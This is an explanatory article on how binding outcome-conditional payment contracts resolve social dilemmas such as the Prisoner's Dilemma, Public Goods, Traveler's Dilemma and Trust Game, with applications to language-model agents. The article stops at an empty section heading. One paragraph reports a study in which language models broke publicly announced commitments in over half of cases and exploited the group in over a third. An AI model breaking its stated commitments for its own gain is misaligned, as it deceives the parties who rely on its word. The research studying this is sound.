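# Outcome-conditional contracts and cooperation in social dilemmas

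## Social dilemmas and the idea of paying according to the outcome

An outcome-conditional contract is a binding rule that players set before a game and that transfers payoff between them according to the actions they all take. A game here is any situation where several parties each choose an action and each party's result depends on everyone's choices. Such contracts matter most in social dilemmas, where each player gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. In fishing, for example, each boat earns more by landing a bigger catch, but if every boat does so, the stock collapses. Payments can change these incentives, and governments already use them. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give the example of subsidies that cover firms' costs of cutting their greenhouse-gas emissions.

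The theory comes from economics. In recent years, computer scientists have applied it to AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals for a user or company and increasingly have to deal with one another.

### Four games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on four small games, which are the examples from here on. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

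| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Public Goods game spreads the same problem over three players. Each holds one unit and either keeps it or puts it into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.5, and all three players split it equally, whether they paid in or not. A unit in the pool therefore returns only half a unit to the player who gave it. Since the players are interchangeable, one player's payoffs describe the whole game:

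| | Neither other player contributes | One other contributes | Both others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Keep | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

In the Traveler's Dilemma two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the dearer one earns the lower price minus 2. The two sellers are interchangeable, so the table gives the earnings of just one of them:

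| | Rival asks 2 | Rival asks 3 | Rival asks 4 | Rival asks 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Ask 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

In the Trust Game, the two players face different choices. An investor has already given a trustee 1 dollar and decides whether to give another 4. The trustee's business quadruples the money it holds. The trustee chooses whether to split the proceeds equally or keep them all, without seeing the investor's decision.

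| | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Investor hands over 4 more | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| Investor holds back | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

### What self-interested players do

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so it is a dominant action, meaning one that is best for a player whatever the others do. (An action is weakly dominant if it is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better.) Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1.

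Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If one player switches to cooperating while the other defects, the switching player's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. Yet it has the highest welfare, which is the sum of all players' payoffs. Welfare is 4 when both cooperate, 3 when only one defects, and 2 when both defect.

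The payoffs stand for everything the players care about. If Row felt bad about exploiting Column, a correct table would already include that, and there might be no dilemma.

Public Goods works the same way. Keeping the unit earns a player half a unit more in every column, so three self-interested players keep everything and get 1 each when they could have had 1.5. The other two games take more reasoning. In Trust, only the trustee has a dominant action, which is to keep the money. An investor who expected sharing would hand over the 4 dollars, since 10 beats 6, but one who expects the trustee to keep it holds back, and both end with 4. In the Traveler's Dilemma, neither seller starts with a dominant action. A price of 5 is never better than 4 and sometimes worse, so a careful seller rules it out. With 5 gone, 4 can be ruled out in favor of 3 for the same reason, and then 3 in favor of 2,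 so both sellers finish at 2. Each seller has to trust the other's reasoning as well as their own, which is a demanding assumption, but 2 and 2 is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

### A payment that changes the answer

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives about the simplest contract that solves the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Under it, a player who defects owes the other 1.5. If both defect, the debts cancel. The paper's payoffs are all 3 lower than the ones above, but this doesn't change how the actions compare, so the example applies here too. The game before any contract is called the base game, and the payment is called the transfer.

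| Outcome (Row, Column) | Base game | Transfer | Under the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | none | 2, 2 |
| Row cooperates, Column defects | 0, 3 | Column pays Row 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Row defects, Column cooperates | 3, 0 | Row pays Column 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | debts cancel | 1, 1 |

With the transfer, Row gets 2 by cooperating against a cooperator and 1.5 by defecting. Against a defector, Row gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is now the dominant action, and mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium. Without the transfer, defecting brought Row an extra 1 in either case, so any transfer above 1 would make cooperating dominant in this game. The general calculation is in the next section.

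Self-interested players would sign the contract, because each gets 2 with it and only 1 in the base game without it. Neither needs to like or trust the other. If both then play sensibly, neither ever pays the transfer, because the prospect of paying it makes defecting worse for them than cooperating.

Either player also remains free to defect and pay the transfer. In the scheme of Christoffersen and colleagues, the transfer is applied directly to each agent's reward, so an agent can choose an action that the contract penalizes but cannot break the contract by withholding the payment.

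Adding a contract stage, in which players offer, accept or refuse payments before play, calls for a stricter notion of equilibrium. Suppose Row can propose the 1.5 contract and Column can accept or refuse it. If Column plans to refuse any proposal, Row therefore proposes nothing, and both defect, the result is a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by changing only their own plan. But Column's plan is an empty threat, since if Row did propose the contract, Column would get 2 by accepting and 1 by refusing. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out this threat by requiring the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Some bad outcomes can still survive. If both players must accept at the same moment, one player's acceptance alone has no effect, and Tewolde and colleagues note that universal refusal followed by defection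 can remain a subgame perfect equilibrium.

This arithmetic assumes transferable utility, meaning that a payment lowers the payer's payoff by exactly as much as it raises the receiver's. When Column defects alone and pays 1.5, the payoffs move from 0 and 3 to 1.5 and 1.5, and welfare stays at 3. Such a contract therefore raises welfare only by changing what people do. The assumption is often close enough for money paid between two firms, but it fails for something like an heirloom, which may mean far more to its owner than to anyone who receives it.

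### Why promises, leadership and gifts fall short

Talking is simpler than using a contract, which somebody has to enforce. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that bind nobody and don't directly change the payoffs. Suppose Row and Column each promise to cooperate. A player who believes the other's promise still expects to earn 3 by breaking their own and 2 by keeping it. A player who doesn't believe it expects to earn 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore remains dominant.

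Language models do break such promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that they had publicly announced a certain action in a one-shot game. The models then saw the other players' announcements and chose their actions in private. On average, they departed from their announcement in 56.6% of cases. This figure needs some care because the researchers assigned the announcements rather than letting the models choose them, and in some of the six games breaking a promise harms nobody. Where a model could gain at the group's expense, it did so 38.4% of the time on average.

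Other evidence makes talk look more useful. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small open-weight models played ten-round games, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. The messages did not change the payoffs, yet they raised the share of rounds in which both players cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. Without messages, however, two of the four models switched actions almost every round, even in a game where cooperating was dominant, so incentives had little influence on their play. Messages seem to have made these models more consistent, but that gives little reason to expect talk to restrain a player who reads the payoffs correctly and plays only once.

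In Stackelberg leadership, one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before choosing. This does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Column defects whatever Row commits to, taking 3 if Row cooperates, so Row's best commitment is to defect. In the Traveler's Dilemma, a seller who commits to a price of 5 loses the market to a rival at 4 and earns 2, no more than at the bottom price. Tewolde and colleagues class leadership with cheap talk among the devices that cannot resolve social dilemmas, though by their own payoffs the Trust Game looks like an exception. If the trustee could commit to sharing, the investor would hand over the money, since that would yield 10 instead of 6, and the trustee would end with 10 instead of 4. Leadership works there because only the trustee is tempted to defect, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players are, and an unconditional commitment by Row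 does not remove Column's temptation.

A gift comes closer to a contract, since it does move payoff. The difference lies in when the giver becomes bound. Suppose Row hopes to encourage cooperation by rewarding Column after play. Once Column has cooperated, the reward only costs Row something, so a self-interested Row keeps it, and Column can see that coming. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved a similar result for gifts that players choose together with their actions. With N players, a player's payoff changes by

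−(own gift) + (sum of the others' gifts) / (N − 1).

The player controls only the first term, which can only lower their payoff. Giving something is therefore always worse than giving nothing, whatever the others do, and the one-shot game keeps the same equilibria in non-random strategies that it had without gifts. Gifts did help learning agents in games that already had a good equilibrium, by making it less risky to reach, but they cannot create one in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A contract can, because it fixes the payment before the other player chooses. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) describes conditional transfers as "a commitment device rather than a charitable act".

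### From straying cattle to AI agents

The reasoning behind such payments goes back to *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), an article about externalities, the effects of one party's conduct on others. In its main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm, and adding a third steer to the herd destroys another 3 dollars' worth of crops. If the law makes the rancher liable, he pays 3 dollars in damages for the third steer. If it doesn't, the farmer would pay him up to 3 dollars to keep only two, and he gives up that money if he keeps the third. The steer costs him 3 dollars either way, so he keeps it only if it earns more than that after his other costs. As long as bargaining costs nothing, the law determines who pays whom but doesn't affect the size of the herd.

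Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, reduce the argument to one inequality. Suppose your taking action A instead of B makes me better off by x and you worse off by y, with x greater than y. Then I can offer you any payment z for taking A, so long as x ≥ z ≥ y. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, x is 2, y is 1, and the payment z is 1.5. The inequality covers the case where one person pays and the other acts. The problem is harder when everyone acts and everyone can make offers, and Jackson and Wilkie found that contracting can then even lower welfare.

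Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, applied conditional payment to public goods through promises to match other people's contributions. Public radio stations raise money this way when a large donor offers to match what listeners give. Guttman (1982), in *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action*, explains that players in the model first choose the rates at which they will match one another, and then choose their own basic contributions. If the others' matching rates add up to r, a unit in the pool costs a contributor only 1/(1 + r). In the Public Goods game, a unit in the pool is worth half a unit to each player. Without matching it costs a full unit, so nobody gives. If both other players match one for one, r is 2, the cost falls to a third of a unit, and a contributor gains by giving. For identical players with perfect information, the 1978 model predicts an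 efficient supply of the public good without coercion. Guttman (1982) also considers why anyone would honour a matching offer once the other side has paid. His answer was that the players will deal with each other again, and a player who reneges won't be believed next time. An outcome-conditional contract is assumed to be binding from the start, which leaves open who enforces it.

Christoffersen and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. In earlier work by Hughes and colleagues, agents committed to particular actions. An agent would do this only if it increased its own original reward, so no agent would commit to, say, cleaning a river for the benefit of others, whereas an agent paid for each piece of rubbish has a reason to clean.

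One reason to use contracts with language models is that Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected almost every time in the basic versions of the four games. Training or prompting a model to be kinder depends on developers and users wanting a kind agent, and an agent that cooperates unconditionally is easy to exploit. With a contract, each agent only needs to look after its own payoff. In their experiments, each model drafts a contract, all the models vote on the drafts, and the winning contract takes effect if every player accepts it.

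## How large the payments must be

Suppose that a contract is already in force, leaving aside whether self-interested players would have chosen it. Its core is a transfer function, which fixes how much each player owes each other player in every outcome of the base game. Let uᵢ(a) be player i's base payoff in outcome a, and let tᵢⱼ(a) be what i owes j in that outcome. The contract changes i's payoff to

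vᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a) + Σⱼ tⱼᵢ(a) − Σⱼ tᵢⱼ(a),

or the base payoff plus transfers received minus transfers owed. The transfers cancel when all payoffs are added up, so each outcome's welfare stays the same. Christoffersen and colleagues use the same idea for games with many steps. Their transfers can also depend on the state of the game, and a contract can include a one-off payment for signing.

### Equilibrium or dominance

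Economists label the four payoffs of a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma T, R, P and S. T (temptation) goes to a player who defects against a cooperator, R (reward) to each of two cooperators, P (punishment) to each of two defectors, and S (the sucker's payoff) to a player who cooperates alone. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator an amount p, a player faces these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
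|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R | S + p |
| Defect | T − p | P |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator if R > T − p, which means p > T − R. It is better against a defector if S + p > P, which means p > P − S. Cooperation is dominant when p exceeds both T − R and P − S. For mutual cooperation to be a Nash equilibrium, only the first comparison matters, and p = T − R is enough because an equilibrium allows ties. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, both differences are 1, so any transfer above 1 makes cooperation dominant.

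The two thresholds can differ. With T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, T − R is still 1 but P − S is 2. A transfer of 1.5 then gives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 1.5 |
| Defect | 3.5 | 2 |

Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one. A player who expects the other to defect should also defect, so the contract works only if each player trusts the other to cooperate. If the transfer is above 2, each player should cooperate whatever they expect the other to do.

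*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* gives an example in which the payments exactly equal the threshold. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting, whether the other cooperates (T − R) or defects (P − S), and each player promises to pay the other 1 for cooperating. The payments cancel if both cooperate, and neither pays if both defect, so there is a net transfer only when a lone defector pays the cooperator. A fine of 1 for defecting, paid to the other player, would produce the same net transfers. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, as the paper notes, but so does every other outcome, because neither player's action affects their own payoff any more. If the payments were slightly above 1, each player would do better by cooperating.

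Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, count a dilemma as resolved only if a welfare-maximizing outcome is dominant. They argue that players may not settle on the same equilibrium when there are several, and that a player may abandon even a sole equilibrium if they suspect that someone else will. This seems the right standard for agents that have never met, and it often adds little to what players pay, since increasing a transfer that nobody ends up paying costs nothing.

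Very large payments still have drawbacks. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, Column's defection lowers Row's payoff by 2 whatever Row does, so a transfer of 2 fully compensates Row for it if Row cooperates. With a transfer of 5, Row would get 5 if Column defected by mistake and 2 if Column cooperated, which gives Row a reason to provoke mistakes. Transfers between 1 and 2 deter defection without creating that incentive. Players with limited funds can also cover smaller debts more easily.

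### The other three games

In Public Goods, let each player who keeps their unit pay an amount q to each player who contributes. Contributing costs a player half a unit in the base game. Under the contract, a player who switches to contributing stops owing q to every other contributor and starts collecting q from everyone who keeps. Each of the two other players falls into one of these groups, so the switch is always worth 2q. Contributing is dominant if 2q > 0.5, so each contributor must collect more than 0.25 from each non-contributor. With q = 0.3, the payoffs are:

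| | Neither other player contributes | One other contributes | Both others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Keep | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Each payment can be smaller in a larger group. With ten players and the same growth factor of 1.5, a player gains 0.85 by keeping the unit, so the threshold is 0.85 divided by nine, or about 0.094 per payment. A lone holdout would owe each of the nine others this amount, so the total owed does not shrink.

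In the Trust Game, only the trustee has to promise a payment, because an investor who expects sharing already prefers to hand over the extra 4 dollars. If the investor hands over the money, the trustee gets 20 by keeping everything and 10 by sharing, so the payment owed for keeping must exceed 10. If the investor holds back, the trustee gets 4 by keeping and 2 by sharing, so a payment above 2 is enough. A flat payment of 11 would make sharing dominant, but it would overpay an investor who held back. If the trustee then kept everything, that investor would get 15, while one who had handed over the money would get 11. To avoid this, the payment below depends on both players' actions. A trustee who keeps everything owes 11 if the investor handed over the extra 4 dollars and 3 if not.

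| | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Investor hands over 4 more | 10, 10 | 11, 9 |
| Investor holds back | 6, 2 | 7, 1 |

Now both cooperative actions are dominant, although the investor has promised nothing.

The Traveler's Dilemma shows the largest gap between the two standards. Let the cheaper seller pay the dearer one an amount q whenever their prices differ. When both ask 5, the best deviation is to ask 4, which raises a seller's earnings from 5 to 6, so a payment of 1 is enough to make 5 and 5 an equilibrium. But the old equilibrium at 2 and 2 also survives. A seller who moves up from 2 while the rival stays there earns 0 plus the payment, and this beats 2 only if q is above 2. With q = 2.5, one seller's earnings are:

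| | Rival asks 2 | Rival asks 3 | Rival asks 4 | Rival asks 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ask 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ask 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Ask 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

Asking 5 is never worse than any other price and is sometimes better, so it is weakly dominant. The only equilibrium is for both sides to ask 5. Asking 5 is not strictly dominant, because any price above the rival's earns the same.

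### One contract for any game

Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts can support any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the base game. For each such outcome, their proof uses a contract that lets every player who plays their part in that outcome collect an amount M from every other player.

In a game with n players, suppose k of the other players play their parts. The remaining player pays out Mk either way, but receives M(n − 1) for playing the part and nothing for deviating. Playing the part is therefore worth an extra M(n − 1) whatever the others do, and it is strictly dominant once M(n − 1) exceeds the most any player could gain in the base game by deviating.

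If everyone complies, each player is owed M by each of the other n − 1 players and owes each of them M. These payments cancel, so all players receive their base payoffs from the target outcome. With three contributors and M = 0.3, each would be owed 0.6 and owe 0.6, so no money has to move.

M has to exceed 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.25 in Public Goods, 3 in the Traveler's Dilemma and 10 in the Trust Game. The first two figures match the earlier calculations. The Traveler's Dilemma figure is higher than before because this contract makes a price of 5 strictly dominant. In the worst case, a seller who asks 5 against a rival asking 3 earns 1, but would have earned 4 by asking 2. The recipe can also require unnecessary promises, such as the investor's in the Trust Game.

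Tewolde and colleagues simplified the format further in their experiments, where a contract assigns one whole number to each action. A player who chooses an action receives that amount from the other players in equal shares, or pays it to them if the number is negative. Only the difference between the numbers affects a player's choice. To make cooperation strictly dominant, the number for cooperating must exceed the one for defecting by at least 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in Public Goods and 11 in the Trust Game.

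Long games can require much larger sums, because one defection may bring gains over many later steps. Christoffersen and colleagues' main theorem allows transfers of up to Rmax/(1 − γ), where Rmax is the largest reward possible in one step and γ, a number below 1, is the weight an agent gives each step relative to the one before. That limit is the most an agent could earn in the whole game. If Rmax is 1 and γ is 0.99, the limit is 100.

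### Sponsors who promise and never pay

Outsiders can also make conditional payments. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study a sponsor who can only promise the players money that depends on the outcome. The players believe the promise, but the sponsor cannot change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone. The "k" is the most the sponsor may have to pay when no player uses a weakly dominated action.

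In their opening example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much. The sponsor wants them to choose different providers, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose slow. Choosing fast is now dominant for agent 1, who gets 13 instead of 4 if agent 2 chooses fast, and 6 instead of 2 if agent 2 chooses slow. Choosing slow is dominant for agent 2 for similar reasons. The agents therefore choose different providers, and the sponsor pays nothing.

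This does not work for free in every game. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the cheapest way to bring about a particular outcome costs

the sum, over all players, of (the best payoff the player could get by changing only their own action) − (the player's payoff in that outcome).

The cost is therefore zero exactly when the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. In the service example, splitting up was an equilibrium from the start, and the promises only ruled out the alternatives. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium, so a sponsor has to pay. Applying the formula to the four games gives these costs:

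| Game | Sponsor's cost | Rise in welfare before the sponsor's payments |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 2 |
| Public Goods | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 2 | 6 |
| Trust Game | 10 | 12 |

In the first two games, the sponsor spends as much as the value that cooperation creates. It has to raise a cooperator's payoff from 2 to 3, which is what defecting would bring. A contract between the players achieves the same outcomes with no net payment because it can also lower the payoff from defecting by taking money from defectors.

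The two methods can be combined. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 4, 2 and 0, the 1.5 transfer left mutual defection as a second equilibrium, because a player facing a defector got 1.5 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. A sponsor could promise another 0.6 to anyone who cooperated alone. Cooperation would then be dominant, so both players would cooperate and the sponsor would never have to pay.

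The formula is easy to apply to one target outcome. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that if the sponsor would accept any of several outcomes, deciding whether a given budget is enough is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large games. When players have private information that the sponsor cannot see, free implementation is generally impossible.

### Trading a share of everything

A contract can also base payments only on what players earn, regardless of their actions. Under what Willis and colleagues call reward exchange, each player keeps a proportion s of their earnings and divides the rest equally among the others, so everyone has a stake in the others' success. The largest s that still resolves the dilemma is the game's symmetrical self-interest level. When this level is high, exchanging only a small share of earnings is enough to resolve the dilemma.

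In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. Under reward exchange, the player bears only s of the cost and receives 1 − s of the other's gain, so cooperating is better if 2(1 − s) > s, or s < 2/3. The players must each trade slightly more than a third of their earnings. If cooperating costs a player d and gives the others c in total, the general limit for n players is

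s = c / (c + d(n − 1)).

In Public Goods, c is 1 and d is 0.5, so the limit is one half. If c and d stay the same, the limit falls toward zero as groups grow, because each player has a smaller stake in any one other player.

Targeted contracts can sometimes prevent that thinning. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and creates 3. If the benefit is split between both other players, each player can keep at most 3/5 of their reward. If it all goes to the next player in a circle, the limit is still 3/5 under equal exchange but rises to 3/4 under a targeted contract, because each player needs to give a stake only to the one whose action affects them. That 3/4 limit stays the same however many players join the circle. For other games, the paper finds the best targeted shares with a linear program, which maximizes the smallest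 share any player keeps, subject to one linear constraint for each player and each combination of the others' actions. The number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of players. On a laptop, a 17-player game took 86 seconds to solve, and each extra player roughly tripled the time.

Reward exchange is more complicated in the Trust Game than a payment tied to outcomes. If only the trustee gives away a share of earnings, the payoffs from keeping and sharing the money shrink by the same proportion, so keeping it still brings the trustee twice as much. The investor must also give the trustee a share of the investor's earnings, and this works out to each player keeping half of their own.

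Its advantage shows in long games, where a single proportion is much easier to state than a payment for every combination of actions in every situation. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the limit for two simulated worlds, each with seven learning agents. They first trained the agents to pursue only their own reward, then lowered s in steps until the group's total reward recovered. In Commons Harvest, where agents can strip apple patches bare, the limit lay between 0.29 and 0.33. The group collected 295 apples on average at 0.33 and 540 at 0.29. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, the limit was between 0.25 and 0.29. These are rough estimates from five training runs and a coarse set of values for s, but they imply that the agents had to give away about 70 to 75 percent of what they earned.

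## What happens when each player makes offers alone

These calculations take the contract as given. If the players write it themselves, each may want a different one. The simplest procedure lets every player make unilateral offers, which are promises to pay that bind whoever makes them at once and need nobody's agreement. Jackson and Wilkie (2005) found that, with such offers, self-interested players can end up with an inefficient outcome even if everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing to write.

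The model has two stages. First, all players announce their offers at the same time. An offer lists how much its maker will pay each other player in every outcome of the base game, and no payment can be negative. Then everyone sees the offers and plays the game with the changed payoffs. An outcome is supportable if some subgame perfect equilibrium leads to it without anyone randomizing on the way. Players cannot refuse an offer, but they can cancel it by promising the same amount back. If Column promises Row 2 in some outcome, Row can promise Column 2 in the same outcome, so the payments net to zero.

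### How one player rewrites the deal

In Jackson and Wilkie's main example, two people can each pay 5 to supply one unit of a public good. The first unit is worth 4 to each person, and the second is worth another 3. If only one person contributes, the contributor gets 4 − 5 = −1 and the other person gets 4. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2.

| | Column contributes | Column does not |
|---|---|---|
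| Row contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Row does not | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This two-donor game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the obvious remedy is for each player to promise the other 2 for contributing:

| | Column contributes | Column does not |
|---|---|---|
| Row contributes | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Row does not | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Contributing is now weakly dominant, so the deal would work if both players made these offers. But Row can do better with a different offer. Suppose Column still promises 2 for Row's contribution, while Row promises Column 1.1 for every unit that either of them contributes, including Row's own.

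| | Column contributes | Column does not |
|---|---|---|
| Row contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Row does not | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

If Row promises to pay Column when Row itself contributes, this payment cancels more than half of the reward Column offered, and Row no longer wants to contribute. Column then gets 0.1 by contributing and 0 otherwise, so Column contributes alone. Row ends with 2.9 instead of 2, and welfare falls from 4 to 3. Column has the same incentive to deviate, so the two promises of 2 are not an equilibrium. Guttman's matching offers avoid this problem only because they cannot reward anything except the other player's contribution.

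### What each player could secure alone

The solo payoff measures this temptation. It is what a player could secure if only they could offer payments, assuming that each offer leads to the equilibrium that is worst for them. In the two-donor game, Row could offer Column just over 1 for contributing and then contribute nothing. Column would get slightly more than 0 by contributing, and Row would get slightly less than 3. Row can bring the offer as close to 1 as they like, so the solo payoff is 3.

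Jackson and Wilkie prove that, with two players, an outcome is supportable only if it gives each player at least their solo payoff (Theorem 2). In the two-donor game, the solo payoffs add up to 6, but no outcome gives the players more than 4 in total, so no outcome is supportable. In the only equilibria, players choose their offers at random, and all of these equilibria are inefficient.

To prove this, suppose an equilibrium gave Row less than Row's solo payoff. Row could then announce an offer that returns every payment Column has promised and adds the offer Row would make if Column could not make offers. This would cancel Column's promises and give Row the solo payoff. Row would gain by switching, so the original offers were not an equilibrium.

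For an outcome that is already a Nash equilibrium of the base game, the same condition is also sufficient (Theorem 1). Nobody makes an offer, and if a player does, play moves to the equilibrium that is worst for that player. By definition, the player then gets no more than the solo payoff, and so gains nothing by making the offer.

Allowing only one player to make offers can remove a bad equilibrium. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Both choosing A and both choosing B are equilibria. But Row can promise to pay Column 2 if Row chooses B and Column chooses A, which makes A dominant for Column. Both then choose A, and Row never pays. By symmetry, each player's solo payoff is 2, so only the better equilibrium survives.

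Offers can just as easily destroy a good equilibrium:

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Without payments, the players could settle on Up and Left, which has the highest welfare in the table. If only Row can offer payments, Row can make Center dominant for Column and collect almost 3 by playing Middle. If only Column can offer them, Column can make Down dominant for Row and collect almost 3 by playing Right. Each player's solo payoff is 3, and no outcome gives both players that much.

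### When unilateral offers support cooperation

Mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium of the base game, so some payments have to hold it in place, and those payments change what a player can gain by making a different offer. Jackson and Wilkie therefore work out the smallest payments that could do the job. Let πᵢ be player i's payoff in the outcome to be supported. The minimal transfer from i to j in outcome a is

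tᵢⱼ(a) = max(uᵢ(a) − πᵢ, 0) if j plays their part, and 0 otherwise.

With minimal transfers, each player promises to hand over whatever they would gain by deviating alone. A player's modified solo payoff is what they could secure with their own offers while the other player's minimal transfers stay in place. An outcome is supportable exactly when it gives each player at least their modified solo payoff (Theorem 3).

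The article also contains a Prisoner's Dilemma that passes this test:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

To get Column to cooperate while Row defects, Row must pay Column just over 1, because Column would otherwise get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. That leaves Row with slightly less than the 3 it already gets by cooperating.

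The general condition follows from the same comparison. To defect against a cooperating Column, Row has to cover Column's loss from cooperating alone, which is P − S. Row then keeps T − (P − S). This is no better than R if

T − R ≤ P − S.

If the condition fails, both players have solo payoffs above R, so no division of the 2R from mutual cooperation can give each player at least their solo payoff. If the condition holds, Row has no other profitable offer, because when Row cooperates, Column's minimal transfer leaves Column with R from either action, and Row cannot get more than R. In a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, unilateral offers can therefore support mutual cooperation exactly when a player gains no more by defecting against a cooperator than by defecting against a defector.

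In the two-donor game, defecting on a contributor saves the cost of 5 but forgoes a second unit worth 3, for a gain of 2. Defecting on a defector saves the same 5 but forgoes a first unit worth 4, for a gain of 1. The condition fails because the second unit is worth less than the first. If the second were worth more, as when a project needs both partners' work, the condition would hold as a strict inequality. If each contribution were worth the same whether or not the other player contributed, the two sides would be equal.

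That last case includes the Prisoner's Dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues gave to language models, where T − R and P − S are both 1. They summarize the 2005 article as showing that unilateral payments will not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is true of the two-donor game, but it is wrong in general and wrong for their own payoffs. Each solo payoff in their game is 2 and the highest welfare is 4, so mutual cooperation is the only supportable outcome.

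Two separate promises are enough to recreate the contract described at the start. Each player promises to pay the other 1.5 if they defect while the other cooperates. Once Column has made that promise, Row cannot get more than 2 with any other offer. If Row cooperates, Row gets 2 when Column cooperates and 1.5 when Column defects, before paying anything Row has promised. If Row defects, welfare is at most 3, and Column can always get at least 1 by defecting too, so Row gets at most 2.

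Still, the condition holds with no margin. If T were 3.1 instead of 3, each solo payoff would be 2.1, and no outcome would be supportable. Anyone relying on unilateral offers would need to know the payoffs very accurately.

The theorems give different results for the other two-player games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, unilateral offers can support both sellers asking 5. The smallest transfer needed is a payment of 1 from a seller who asks 4 to a rival who asks 5. If Column has promised this payment, Column can always fall back on asking 3. Row can therefore earn at most 5, which is the highest possible welfare minus what Column would earn by asking 3.

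In the Trust Game, the equal split of 10 each is not supportable. The trustee can promise the investor just over 4 for handing over the money and keep the rest. The investor accepts, because holding back against a trustee who keeps everything yields only 4, and the trustee ends with almost 16 instead of 10. The investor's solo payoff is 4. Payoffs of 4 for the investor and 16 for the trustee are supportable, with the trustee keeping the money and paying the investor 4. Welfare reaches its maximum of 20, but the investor gains nothing over mutual defection.

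Jackson and Wilkie also confirm Coase's reasoning when only one side causes harm. If a steel mill's output hurts a laundry, and nothing the laundry does affects the mill, the laundry can pay the mill to produce the efficient amount. The mill has nothing to gain by making its own offers. Efficiency is harder to reach with shared resources such as fisheries, because each user would like to pay the others to hold back while continuing to use the resource heavily.

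### Adding a third player

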